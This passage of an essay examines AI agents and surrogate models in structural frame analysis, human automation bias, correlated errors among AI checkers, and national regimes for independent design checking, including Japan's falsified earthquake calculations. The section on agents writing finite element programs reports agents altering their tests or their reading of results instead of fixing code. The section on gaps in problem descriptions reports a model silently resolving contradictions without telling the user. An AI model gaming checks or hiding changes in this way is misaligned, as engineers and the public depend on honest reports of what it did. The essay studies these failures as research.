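In *A Lightweight Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent System for 2D Frame Structural Analysis*, Geng, Liu and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 plane frames that their later studies reuse. Most have five bays, each 6 m wide and between one and five storeys high. Every beam carries 10 kN/m, a sideways force of 50 kN acts at each floor on the left, and the column bases are fixed, so they can neither move nor turn.

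An agent receives a short text describing one of these frames. It extracts the dimensions, supports, loads and material properties, and works out the coordinates of every node (a point where members meet). It then lists which nodes each beam or column connects, and attaches the supports, member sizes and loads. It writes all this as commands for a solver such as OpenSees or SAP2000, runs the solver and reports the forces.

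AI models can get the floor coordinates wrong, because each one is a running total of storey heights. With storeys of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 m, the floors are at 5, 9, 12, 14 and 15 m. *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which Llama 3.3, an older Meta model, put the top three at 13, 16 and 18 m. Models can also connect the members wrongly. Geng and colleagues' comparison of three solvers shows a frame in which GPT-5.2 ran one beam from the first column to the last, across a bay that had no floor at that level. Llama 3.3 once modelled every bay separately, with no shared nodes, so it produced several unconnected frames instead of one.

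Every test description specifies a frame with fixed bases, so the tests don't measure how well a model chooses supports. Wrongly assuming fixed bases can halve the calculated moment. Suppose a force of 50 kN pushes sideways on the top of a frame 5 m high, with two columns and a stiff beam, so that each column resists 25 kN. With fixed bases, the moment at each end of a column is 25 × 5/2, or 62.5 kNm. If the real bases can turn freely, the moment at the top of each column is 25 × 5, or 125 kNm. The solver accepts either type of base, so it won't catch a wrong choice.

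Agents also attach the wrong properties and loads to members. *Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (Geng, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sometimes gave columns the properties of beams, left loads out or added loads that were not in the description. In the paper's example, the beams have less than half the bending stiffness of the columns, so a column with a beam's properties would appear to carry less load than it really does, and its neighbours would appear to carry more.

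A missing load can be hard to see in the totals. Fifteen beams, each 6 m long and carrying 10 kN/m, support a total of 900 kN. Omitting the load on one beam lowers the total by 60 kN, or about 7%, even though that beam is missing its entire floor load.

Mixed units also cause errors. OpenSees has no built-in units and calculates with whatever numbers it receives. The descriptions give loads in kilonewtons but stiffness in pascals, which are newtons per square metre. If the agent enters a load of 10 instead of 10,000, the sag is a thousand times too small, but the bending moments are still correct in kNm, so an engineer who looks only at the moments would not notice the error. For a simply supported 6 m beam with the properties in the 2025 benchmark, the sag would be 0.016 mm instead of 16 mm.

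When the agent checks the forces against a code of practice, it may rely on rules that do not exist. IStructE warns that language models often invent equations, and advises engineers to look up each one in the code. It gives no figure for how often this happens, and the frame tests did not measure it because they covered only the forces.

### Gaps in the description

Real requests often leave out information. IStructE describes language models as overconfident and unlikely to ask for help. In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether models ask. They created 1,142 cases by taking complete problems from four fields and either removing information or inserting a contradiction. The model had 11 turns to ask questions, one at a time, and write a final specification of the problem. A second language model, given the complete problem, played the user.

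Claude Sonnet 4.6, from February 2026, performed best on the 228 solid mechanics cases with missing information. It produced a complete and correct specification in 51.8% of the cases, and in 43.4% of the cases it did so after asking about everything that was missing. The corresponding figures for GPT-5.2 were 45.2% and 38.2%.

These figures understate how often the models filled individual gaps, because a case counted only if the model filled every gap, and some cases had as many as ten. A model with an 85% chance of filling each gap would complete about half of the cases with four gaps. But the researchers had told the models to look for missing information, and a busy engineer might not give that instruction. The models were weakest on numerical settings and the choice of solver, where they filled about 10 to 21% of the gaps. For a finite element analysis, those settings would normally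 include the mesh.

Models noticed contradictions more readily. In solid mechanics, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, resolved 94.7% of the contradictory cases and told the user about the problem in nearly all of them. GPT-OSS 120B, a smaller OpenAI model, resolved 57.6%, but in more than half of these it fixed the contradiction without mentioning it. If a description gives a span as 6 m in one place and 9 m in another, a model that uses 9 m without saying so may well be right, but the engineer who signs the result won't know that the description was inconsistent.

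An AI judge scored the conversations. In a sample of 80, it agreed with a human rater 87.5% of the time on the final specification, but only 71.2% of the time on whether the model had resolved the problem by asking, so the figures for asking are less certain. None of the five models tested is among the strongest now available.

### Scripts that crash and scripts that run

An error that stops the solver usually wastes a few minutes, but if the solver finishes, the wrong result can end up in a building. How often each kind of error occurs depends on the model. Geng and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from late 2025, to write a complete script for each of the 20 frames, ten times for each solver. In OpenSees, 51% of GPT-5.2's scripts ran but only 18% gave the correct forces, so about two in three of the scripts that ran were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro was correct 79% of the time, and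 all of its scripts that ran gave the right answer.

Neither model produced a correct file for the commercial programs SAP2000 and ETABS, mostly because of formatting errors. For example, SAP2000 requires a table called "LOAD PATTERN DEFINITIONS", which GPT-5.2 often called "LOAD PATTERNS". Such failures are fairly harmless because engineers can't use a file that does not open.

But crashes can hide other errors. In the 2025 study, Llama 3.3 wrote 200 scripts for the frames and none of them ran. Faulty definitions of beams and columns caused 61% of the failures, and faulty nodes caused another 27.5%. When the researchers corrected the syntax by hand to see the geometry, they found the disconnected bays. An agent that keeps repairing its script until it runs may automatically fix the errors that the solver reports and leave the unreported ones in place.

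GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had to answer in a single attempt, without being able to import the file and read the error message, as an agent normally can. The zeros for SAP2000 and ETABS are therefore a poor guide to what a current agent could achieve, but they do show that a model can have considerable knowledge of structures without knowledge of the software.

### Dividing the work among agents

Geng and colleagues got much better results from smaller models by giving each one a narrow task. The table shows the share of correct runs in three of their studies.

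| Frames and solver | Published | One general model, one answer | Several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 plane frames, OpenSees | March 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 37%, GPT-4o 0% | 99% |
| 20 plane frames, OpenSees | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro 79%, GPT-5.2 18% | 98% |
| 20 plane frames, SAP2000 and ETABS | April 2026 | both models 0% | 100% and 99% |
| 10 three-dimensional frames, SAP2000 | June 2026 | GPT-5.4 0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0% | 90% |

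In the March system, one agent plans the order of construction, a second works out the nodes and a third works out the members. Ordinary code then checks for duplicates, members whose ends match no node, and nodes that connect to nothing. If it finds any, the second and third agents try again, up to five times. Because these two agents calculate the coordinates separately, the code would probably catch an error such as one agent putting a floor at 13 m when the other ends the column at 12 m. However, none of the checks compares the loads with the description, so a beam without its load would pass.

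The June study measured how much dividing the work among agents improves accuracy. On three of the three-dimensional frames, the full system was correct in 90%, 80% and 90% of runs. Without the agent that first splits the building into floors, accuracy fell to 30%, 50% and 20%. When the researchers merged the two agents that write the script into one, all 30 runs failed.

The length of the task explains much of this. A script for a three-dimensional frame can have more than a thousand lines. By the formula used earlier for spreadsheets, an error rate of one line in 10,000 would spoil about 10% of thousand-line scripts, which is close to the full system's failure rate. People make errors in far more than one in 10,000 spreadsheet cells, although the lines of such a script are repetitive and their errors are not independent.

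*Human-Enhanced Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026) reports a similar pattern for concrete bridge barriers. An agent that built the geometry in stages succeeded in 40% of cases, or 80% if it could retry. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5, which had to produce the whole model at once, never succeeded.

The high scores for frames apply to a narrow class of structures. The plane-frame systems handle only vertical columns and horizontal beams, and cannot yet model diagonal bracing or a cantilever. Experts wrote the rules that the March system's agents follow to add each new storey. Most of the descriptions also followed a fixed template that left nothing out, although the March system handled descriptions that three architecture students wrote in their own words.

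### Feedback from the solver

In the frame tests, the size of every member was already set. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the language model choose the member sizes for 44 beams, trusses and frames. A finite element program then analysed each design, and a second program compared the results with limits on stress, sag and slenderness.

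Without feedback, DeepSeek V4 produced passing designs in 56.8% of runs, whether it answered a single prompt, had the tools available or worked as a team of five agents. The researchers then had the checking program list each violation and its size, such as a beam sagging 21% too much, and let the model try again up to ten times. With this feedback and a second round of adjustments to improve designs that already passed, the pass rate rose to 98.6%. The designs also used 5.8% less material on average, because the system trimmed oversized members.

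Using more agents helped with the three-dimensional frames but not with choosing a beam size, probably because that is a short task. The model lacked the result of a calculation, and another agent without that result could not supply it.

Only about six of the 440 runs with feedback failed, all of them on frames, and the system marked those designs as failed. But this is weaker evidence than 440 separate cases would provide, because the researchers ran each of 44 cases ten times with the model set to give nearly the same answer every time. The program that guided the repairs also decided which designs passed. If the model had misread a 9 m span as 6 m, the program would have checked the shorter beam and might have passed it, although the real beam would sag about five times as much under the same load per metre.

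Luo and colleagues recognise this danger. Before the analysis, their system shows the user a picture of the structure with its dimensions, supports and loads, and waits for confirmation. Its automatic check of the supports is much weaker, because it requires only one restrained movement, whereas a plane frame needs at least three to stay in place. Solver feedback can therefore correct a poor design of the modelled structure, but a person still has to confirm that the model represents the right structure.

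### Agents that write the finite element program

Some researchers ask the language model to write the solver as well. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) sets 33 programming tasks at the level of a first graduate course. Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 of them at least once in five attempts, and 26 in all five.

By November 2026 the benchmark needed harder problems, so Hamdi and colleagues tested 15 models on their 17 new tasks, which included plates, vibrating structures and materials that deform permanently. Without running any code, Claude Fable 5.1 was correct in 87.1% of attempts, and GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon were each correct in 82.4%. Accuracy depended heavily on the task. Fourteen of the models divided a circle into triangles correctly every time, but only four of the 75 attempts to derive formulas for a special triangular plate element were correct.

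The researchers also asked the models to write tests that would accept a correct program and reject faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests doing both. Claude Fable 5.1, which was best at writing programs, scored only 49.9%. How well a model produces calculations is evidently a poor guide to how well it can check them.

This weakness mattered when agents tested their own programs. Besides the tests that shared an error with the program, Hamdi and colleagues found that 73.1% of the 249 failed submissions had tests that covered too little. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested one solver only on a perfect cube, and the solver then failed on distorted elements, the kind that misled the designers of Sleipner A. In 70.3% of the failures, the agent relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that a wrong program can also have. GPT-5.6 Luna once allowed an error larger than the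 movement it was calculating, so a program that always returned zero would have passed. In 12% of cases, the agent changed the test, or its reading of the result, instead of correcting the program.

Having a second model test the program seems to reduce errors. In one arrangement, GPT-6 Astra wrote the program and Claude Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source code, sending back comments until it approved the program. The chance of three correct attempts in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra alone. However, Astra alone could not run its code, so the tester may not account for all of the improvement. Claude also approved six incorrect programs out of 85.

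People make mistakes on such problems too. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) tested models of mechanisms and flexible bodies. The best commercial language model found about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the simpler problems. Its error rate was therefore low enough for it to be useful for finding people's mistakes, though nobody could rely on it to find them all.

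### Surrogate models

An engineer might build a surrogate model for tank walls by running a thousand finite element analyses with different depths and thicknesses, then training a neural network to reproduce the stresses. If the roof was modeled as holding the wall in place in every analysis, the network's answers will depend on that assumption without showing it.

Training usually reduces the average error over all points and designs, and a low average can hide a large error in a small area. Suppose an analysis gives the stress at 10,000 points on a plate with a hole, and 20 of those points lie at the edge of the hole, where the stress is highest and decides whether the plate cracks. If the network's stress is 50% too low at those 20 points and within 1% everywhere else, its average error is at most about 1.1%. Wade and Teferra's heat-conduction problem showed a similar gap between the average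 error and the worst error.

The forces predicted by a surrogate may also fail to balance the loads. In a finite element analysis the nodal forces balance the loads, as they did for the Sleipner wall, but an ordinary network does not enforce this. For the four-metre tank, it could give a shear force of 70 kN at the base although the water pushes with 78 kN. Developers can penalise imbalance during training, which reduces it but may not eliminate it. Some instead build the balance into the network's structure.

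Outside its training data, a network's output depends only on the shape of the function it has fitted. In many common networks, that function continues in roughly a straight line. For a network trained on tanks up to 4 m deep, a straight line from the last point would give a moment of about 262 kNm at 6 m. This is 26% below the true value of 353 kNm, because the moment grows with the cube of the depth. Engineers met the same problem with the Crater formula, but in that case the volume of the foam made the problem obvious.

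Claims about how much faster surrogates are than solvers may also be overstated. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) found that 60 of 76 papers claiming machine learning had outperformed a standard numerical method on fluid problems had used a weak baseline. A baseline is weak, for instance, if the solver runs at much higher accuracy than the network, because a coarser mesh might match the network's accuracy in far less time. The proportion may differ for structural problems, which the review did not cover, but engineers should still find out how fast a well-chosen solver would be before accepting a surrogate's errors for the sake of its speed.

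### Failures in service

As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of investigators tracing a physical failure or an injury to a calculation by a language model or a surrogate. The errors described above all come from tests.

This is only weak evidence that such calculations are safe in practice. Agents that can analyse a whole frame are very recent, and buildings take years to design and construct. The roof at Hartford stood for five years before it fell, and the wrong air change rates in Edinburgh went uncorrected for seven years without hurting anyone. Nobody has published a count of the finished designs that rest on AI-produced calculations, so nobody can say how many failures to expect. An investigator might also fail to recognise that an AI system's error caused a failure, because a beam without its load looks the same in an input file whether a person or an AI system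 left the load out.

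## Why reviewers miss errors in computer output

An engineer who checks an input file before construction may miss a beam that has no load assigned to it. People search less carefully when a computer's work looks complete and has usually been right. Firms also tend to add checks that share a weakness with the calculation, and these checks will probably miss the same error.

### Automation bias

In recent experiments, programmers and doctors who review the work of AI systems show the same automation bias as the physicists in Panama.

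Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, asked 36 people who knew Python to write small functions with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied tests did not catch. The researchers had warned participants that these tests covered only basic functions, but participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors. They rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed an error.

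The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the error and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. The seven advanced programmers caught 57% of the errors, and the six beginners caught 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Specialists also miss errors in computer output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The most experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

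Training in AI does not remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who could consult deliberately flawed suggestions from GPT-4o scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose suggestions had no errors.

These figures may overstate the danger for an engineer doing familiar work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a study in real clinics, found no sign that doctors had copied the chatbot's assessments into their notes, though this does not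 show whether they would have caught a wrong assessment. But the physicists in Panama and the engineers who explained away the sagging roof at Hartford were also experts doing their own jobs.

The effort of checking also matters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra work. Rebuilding a structural model takes far longer than rereading a printout, so a busy engineer has a strong reason to only reread the printout.

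### Why people miss rare errors more often

Reviewers also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have mostly studied this by having people search images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

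*Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* gives two likely reasons why people miss targets they don't expect. People who expect to find nothing stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. But in *No stone unturned*, people who had to turn virtual cubes to find a letter missed rare targets more often than common ones, even though they did not spend less time searching. Making reviewers spend longer on each calculation may therefore not be enough.

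It is partly reasonable for reviewers to want stronger evidence of an error when errors are rare. Suppose an odd-looking stress is 20 times as likely to appear in a wrong calculation as in a right one. If one calculation in 100 is wrong, an odd stress means about a 17% chance of an error. If one in 1,000 is wrong, the chance is only about 2%. At that rate, a reviewer who investigates every odd stress will find nothing about 49 times out of 50 and may stop investigating, although a collapse is far worse than 50 afternoons spent on recalculation.

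Better software therefore improves safety by less than the drop in its error rate suggests. Suppose a tool makes errors in 1 of 100 outputs and reviewers catch 80% of them, so that 0.2% of outputs are wrong after review. A better tool makes errors in 1 of 1,000, but reviewers catch only 40% of them, leaving 0.06% wrong. The tool's error rate has fallen tenfold, but the error rate after review has fallen only about threefold. If the better tool had only halved the error rate, to 1 in 200, the same drop in vigilance would have left 0.3% wrong, more than before.

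These catch rates are assumptions, but Wolfe's results follow a similar pattern. When targets became 50 times rarer, missed targets became only about 12 times rarer, falling from 3.5% of all images to 0.3%.

A system's steady performance also makes people less watchful. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* reports an experiment in which 40 people monitored an automated system during a flight simulation. They were substantially worse at detecting its failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied.

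Reviewers who decide by majority vote can miss more errors than a single reviewer would. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analyzed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the images showed a cancerous cell, the average student missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. If each reviewer is more likely to miss an error than to see it, most of the group will usually miss it. A firm that investigates every objection, even if only one reviewer raises it, avoids this problem but must deal with more false alarms.

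### What helps reviewers and what does not

In a second experiment, Epping and colleagues had 290 people on a medical labeling platform look for the same cells. People got feedback on some images, which had known answers, but not on the others. Among the images without feedback, 20% were always cancerous. When half of the images with feedback were cancerous, instead of 20%, people missed fewer cancers in the images without feedback and raised more false alarms. An engineering firm could similarly give its reviewers old calculations with known errors, as long as it kept those calculations apart from live projects.

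A visible failure also makes people more careful, but apparently not for long. In Dissanayake's study, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden errors when the previous task had visibly failed its tests. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden error, they caught 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and participants caught no more errors overall after a visible failure than before one.

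Reviewers seem to do better if they reach their own conclusion before seeing the computer's. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* summarizes studies in which a computer marked possible tumors on medical images. Marks shown at the start misled the people reading the images more than marks shown after their first decision. This is a reason for engineers to do a hand check before opening the program's results.

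Warnings about a particular answer can help too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 72 physicians were given six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, although the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

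*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* concludes that explanations from an AI system do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that letting the system withhold advice when it was unsure reduced the harm from automation bias overall but led to more missed diagnoses.

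### Two checks with a shared cause

Common-cause errors can take away most of the value of a second check. Suppose each of two checks misses 10% of errors. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. Now let p be the share of errors that each check misses, and β the fraction of those misses that come from a shared cause, such as the same wrong library entry. A shared cause defeats both checks at once, while the other misses coincide only by chance, so together they miss

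βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If two checks each miss 10% of errors and half of those misses share a cause, about 5.3% of errors will get past both (0.05 + 0.05²). That is five times the 1% that would get past two independent checks. A third check with the same weakness would reduce the figure only to about 5.0%. At Sleipner, another formal review of the same kind would probably have helped very little.

Engineers can't usually measure β, because they rarely find out which errors every check missed. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment that could measure shared failures in software. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the project with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor.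 The researchers accepted a program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random cases.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others succeeded more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 cases and one from California on 936. They failed together on 325 cases, when chance would have produced about two. Comparing their outputs was still worthwhile, because it would have revealed at least 611 of the California program's failures, but it was much less reliable than it would have been if the programs had failed independently.

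About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. For instance, the programs had to determine whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is zero or 180 degrees. More than one programmer forgot the second possibility. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for the common faults they examined. They thought some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They used short programs, mostly written by people with little professional experience, and warned that their result might not apply to other software.

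### One AI model checking another

Language models have made it easy to write several versions of a program, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with this again. The question of whether the versions' errors are independent also applies when one model writes a calculation and another checks it.

Different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The more accurate the two models were, the more their errors matched, even after the researchers accounted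 for shared developers. Using one model's answers to grade another overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because shared mistakes were marked as correct.

Adding more AI models to a review does not solve the problem of missed errors, because the models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine AI judges carried about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5% of the time. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so treating any disagreement as a warning would have exposed most of the errors that the vote concealed, though it would also have raised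 many false alarms.

How often models fail on the same problems varies by subject. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) reports that all the models tested failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, while each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one model. Neither figure is a good guide to how often models would all fail on the same problem in structural analysis.

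Choosing a checking model from a different family seems sensible, but the benefit may be small. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If each accepts a share p of false claims and their errors have a correlation ρ, both accept

p² + ρp(1 − p)

Gorbett and colleagues read models' judgments from their internal activity and measured average correlations of 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, both are wrong 4.2% of the time at the first correlation and 3.3% at the second. The share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and only slightly lower, at 8.9%, across them. With another way of reading the activity, the share was slightly higher across families. The models' accuracy made more difference than whether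 they shared a family. These were openly available models judging simple claims, so the figures may differ for the best current models checking calculations. Still, IStructE's advice that the checker should use a different language model from the designer probably offers only modest protection.

Whether a checking model sees the first model's answer also matters. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model adopts another system's wrong answer more readily when it resembles an error the model would be likely to make itself. A checking model that sees a wrong answer is therefore most likely to accept it when the two models share a weakness. People under time pressure may not notice the shared weakness. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software student described getting stuck on a problem and using a different AI model as a check, but the models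 "kept giving similar answers".

A conventional solver has less in common with a language model than a second language model does, but it can't correct a misread span. Yang and Wang checked every answer in their set of mechanics problems with two independent reference solvers, and some with OpenSees as well.

### Teams of AI agents

When several agents share a job, each may also leave the checking to the others, as people in groups often do. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested for it in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) by having either one agent or a team write a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the team, a manager agent divided the work among eight coding agents. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per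 patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for a single agent's. With the less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about 1 point. But when the agents built a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A firm that has tested one agent therefore can't tell how a team of the same agents will perform.

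In the sepsis task, teams tested the complete program less often than single agents did, found harmful results less often, and were less likely to try to fix those they found. Together, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, though the link was weaker for the news recommender. Srinivasan and colleagues found that neither a group chat nor having agents review each other's work, with or without instructions to focus on safety, reliably closed the gap.

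The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write down the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work, and to make one coding agent responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams close to the single agent's level of safety in nearly every case. One exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind on the news recommender.

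An agent responsible for the whole structural model might notice a missing beam load in Geng and colleagues' frame system, which has no automatic check on the loads. This is an extrapolation, because Srinivasan and colleagues studied a choice between conflicting goals rather than calculation mistakes, and they tested only Claude models. All the agents in a team ran on the same AI model, so a safety lead could make sure that someone checked the complete program but still share the other agents' misconceptions.

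## Independent checking: how it is organised and how it has failed

Engineers in the same design office can share a misconception, as can AI agents that run on the same model. Many countries therefore require people outside the design team to check important structures. These checks can still fail. In Japan, inspection bodies approved dozens of buildings whose earthquake calculations an architect had falsified. In Florida, an outside firm certified a footbridge without checking the joint that later failed.

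### The British categories

Britain's system grew out of the collapse of several bridges during construction around 1970. The bridges had steel box girders, which are hollow beams of welded plates. Firth, in *Learning from history*, reports 4 deaths at Milford Haven in Wales, 35 at the West Gate Bridge in Melbourne and 12 near Koblenz in Germany. The British government appointed a committee under the scientist Alec Merrison. After the committee's interim report, the government partly closed 42 bridges and delayed the construction of 61 others, according to the record of Parliament (Hansard, 1971).

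Merrison's committee recommended an independent check of the permanent design, and another of the contractor's method of putting up the bridge. The government then divided the work between the highway authority and a checker, and that division is still in place. The authority agrees the loads, standards and methods before detailed design begins, but only the checker examines the calculations.

National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025, since superseded) sorts structures into four categories. In categories 0 and 1, which include most simple spans under 20 m, another engineer, who may belong to the design team, checks the design. In category 2, a separate team must check it, but that team can come from the same firm. In category 3, a separate organisation must check it. This category covers complex structures, such as those with a span over 50 m, an unconventional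 design, or post-tensioned concrete (concrete compressed by tensioned steel).

The checker's model must be independent of the designer's, and the two sides may not exchange calculation sheets. They may use different methods and compare results as they go. But both sign the document that records the agreed loads and methods, so a wrong assumption in it would affect both calculations. The highway authority's review of that document is the main protection against this.

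### Germany, Singapore and the Eurocodes

German states recognise individual engineers as checkers, based on their experience and expertise. These engineers review the calculations, often by doing comparative calculations of their own, and usually also inspect the reinforcement on site.

Singapore introduced accredited checkers after the Hotel New World collapsed in 1986 and killed 33 people. Its design had left out the building's own weight. An accredited checker must have no financial or professional interest in the project, and must calculate the key structural elements without using the designer's calculations.

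The Eurocodes, Europe's shared design codes, suggest three levels of supervision in an advisory annex to the 2002 version of EN 1990. Designers check their own work on structures such as farm buildings, and a colleague checks ordinary buildings. A different organisation checks structures whose failure would have very serious consequences, such as a concert hall.

| Regime | Structures covered | Who chooses and pays the checker |
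|---|---|---|
| British trunk roads | Most highway structures, with a separate organisation for category 3 | Designer proposes the category 3 checker and the authority agrees; payment depends on the contract |
| Germany | Most buildings larger than small houses; details vary by state | Usually the building authority chooses; the owner pays on a fixed scale |
| Singapore | Most building works except minor ones | Developer chooses and pays |
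| Eurocode annex, strictest level | Structures with very serious consequences of failure | Left to each country |
| Japan before 2007 | Nearly all new buildings | Applicant chooses a local authority or private body and pays its fee |
| Florida footbridge, 2018 | Complex or unusual bridges | Design and construction team chooses a state-qualified firm and pays |

A checker chosen by the designer or developer has a reason to be quick, cheap and agreeable. Germany's fixed fees remove competition on price, and a checker appointed by the authority does not need to please the designer. But the Japanese scandal suggests that payment is only part of the problem.

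### Falsified printouts in Japan

Hidetsugu Aneha was an architect who did structural calculations for other design firms. He used government-approved software, and reviewers tended to trust its printouts. Aneha ran the program with earthquake forces that were far too small, so slender columns with little steel passed. He then combined pages from that run with pages from a run that used the correct forces.

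Aneha falsified the data for 98 condominiums and hotels, 56 of them built by one client, Kimura Construction, according to The Japan Times' *Trail to the epicenter of faulty math* (2006). Building Design+Construction's *Japanese police raid 117 buildings looking faulty plans* reports that four buildings in Tokyo had only 26 to 33% of the required earthquake strength. An earthquake that would only crack the walls of a properly built block might have brought them down. At least 12 hotels closed and 2,200 people lost their homes, according to an early count in Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Japanese buildings fraudulently designed*. A court sentenced Aneha to five years in prison.

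Private inspection bodies had approved most of the buildings. But in Inman's *Earthquake code snafu raises disaster concerns worldwide* (2005), a commentator named Buntrock pointed out that local authorities had passed six, which they seemed to have "rubber-stamped". Those officials did not depend on the developer for business, so commercial pressure cannot fully explain why the checks failed. Neither the private inspectors nor the officials seem to have compared the pages of the printout with each other.

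That comparison would have been easy. For a mid-rise concrete building in Tokyo, the basic Japanese check uses a sideways earthquake force at ground level of about 20% of the building's weight. If the building weighs 60,000 kN, the shear forces in the ground-floor columns and walls must add up to about 12,000 kN. If they add up to 6,000 kN, the program used half the required force, regardless of the force shown on the input page.

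An experienced person could also see the problem in the drawings. The Japan Times' *Aneha seen as just part of problem* (2006) reports that the architect Haruyasu Kawaguchi looked at one of the condominiums for a television programme. The columns had the same unusually small amount of steel from the second floor to the tenth, although lower columns normally need more.

From June 2007, Japan required a second review by structural experts for buildings with more advanced calculations. It also extended the time limit for approval from 21 days to 35, or 70 in difficult cases. GBRC, one of the new review bodies, recalls in *各部署の現状と今後の展望* that qualified reviewers were hard to find because the government was still certifying them. People had feared 70,000 cases a year, more than the system could handle, but the number stayed between 10,000 and 20,000.

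The delays were severe at first. Government statistics show that builders started 44% fewer homes in September 2007 than a year earlier, partly because detailed guidance came late and design software did not yet match the new rules. A year after the reform, Japan's structural engineers complained in a JSCA statement, *建築基準法等改正一年経過後の実情について* (2008), that some reviewers demanded needless calculations.

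The second review seems to find real gaps. *構造計算適合性判定における指摘事項の事例等について*, guidance from a council of building officials (日本建築行政会議), reports that reviewers were still asking for more explanation in many applications 15 years later. Designers could have avoided many of these requests by rechecking their own assumptions or explaining the parts of the building that their software could not represent. The number of unsafe buildings the reviews have stopped is unknown.

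### The Florida footbridge

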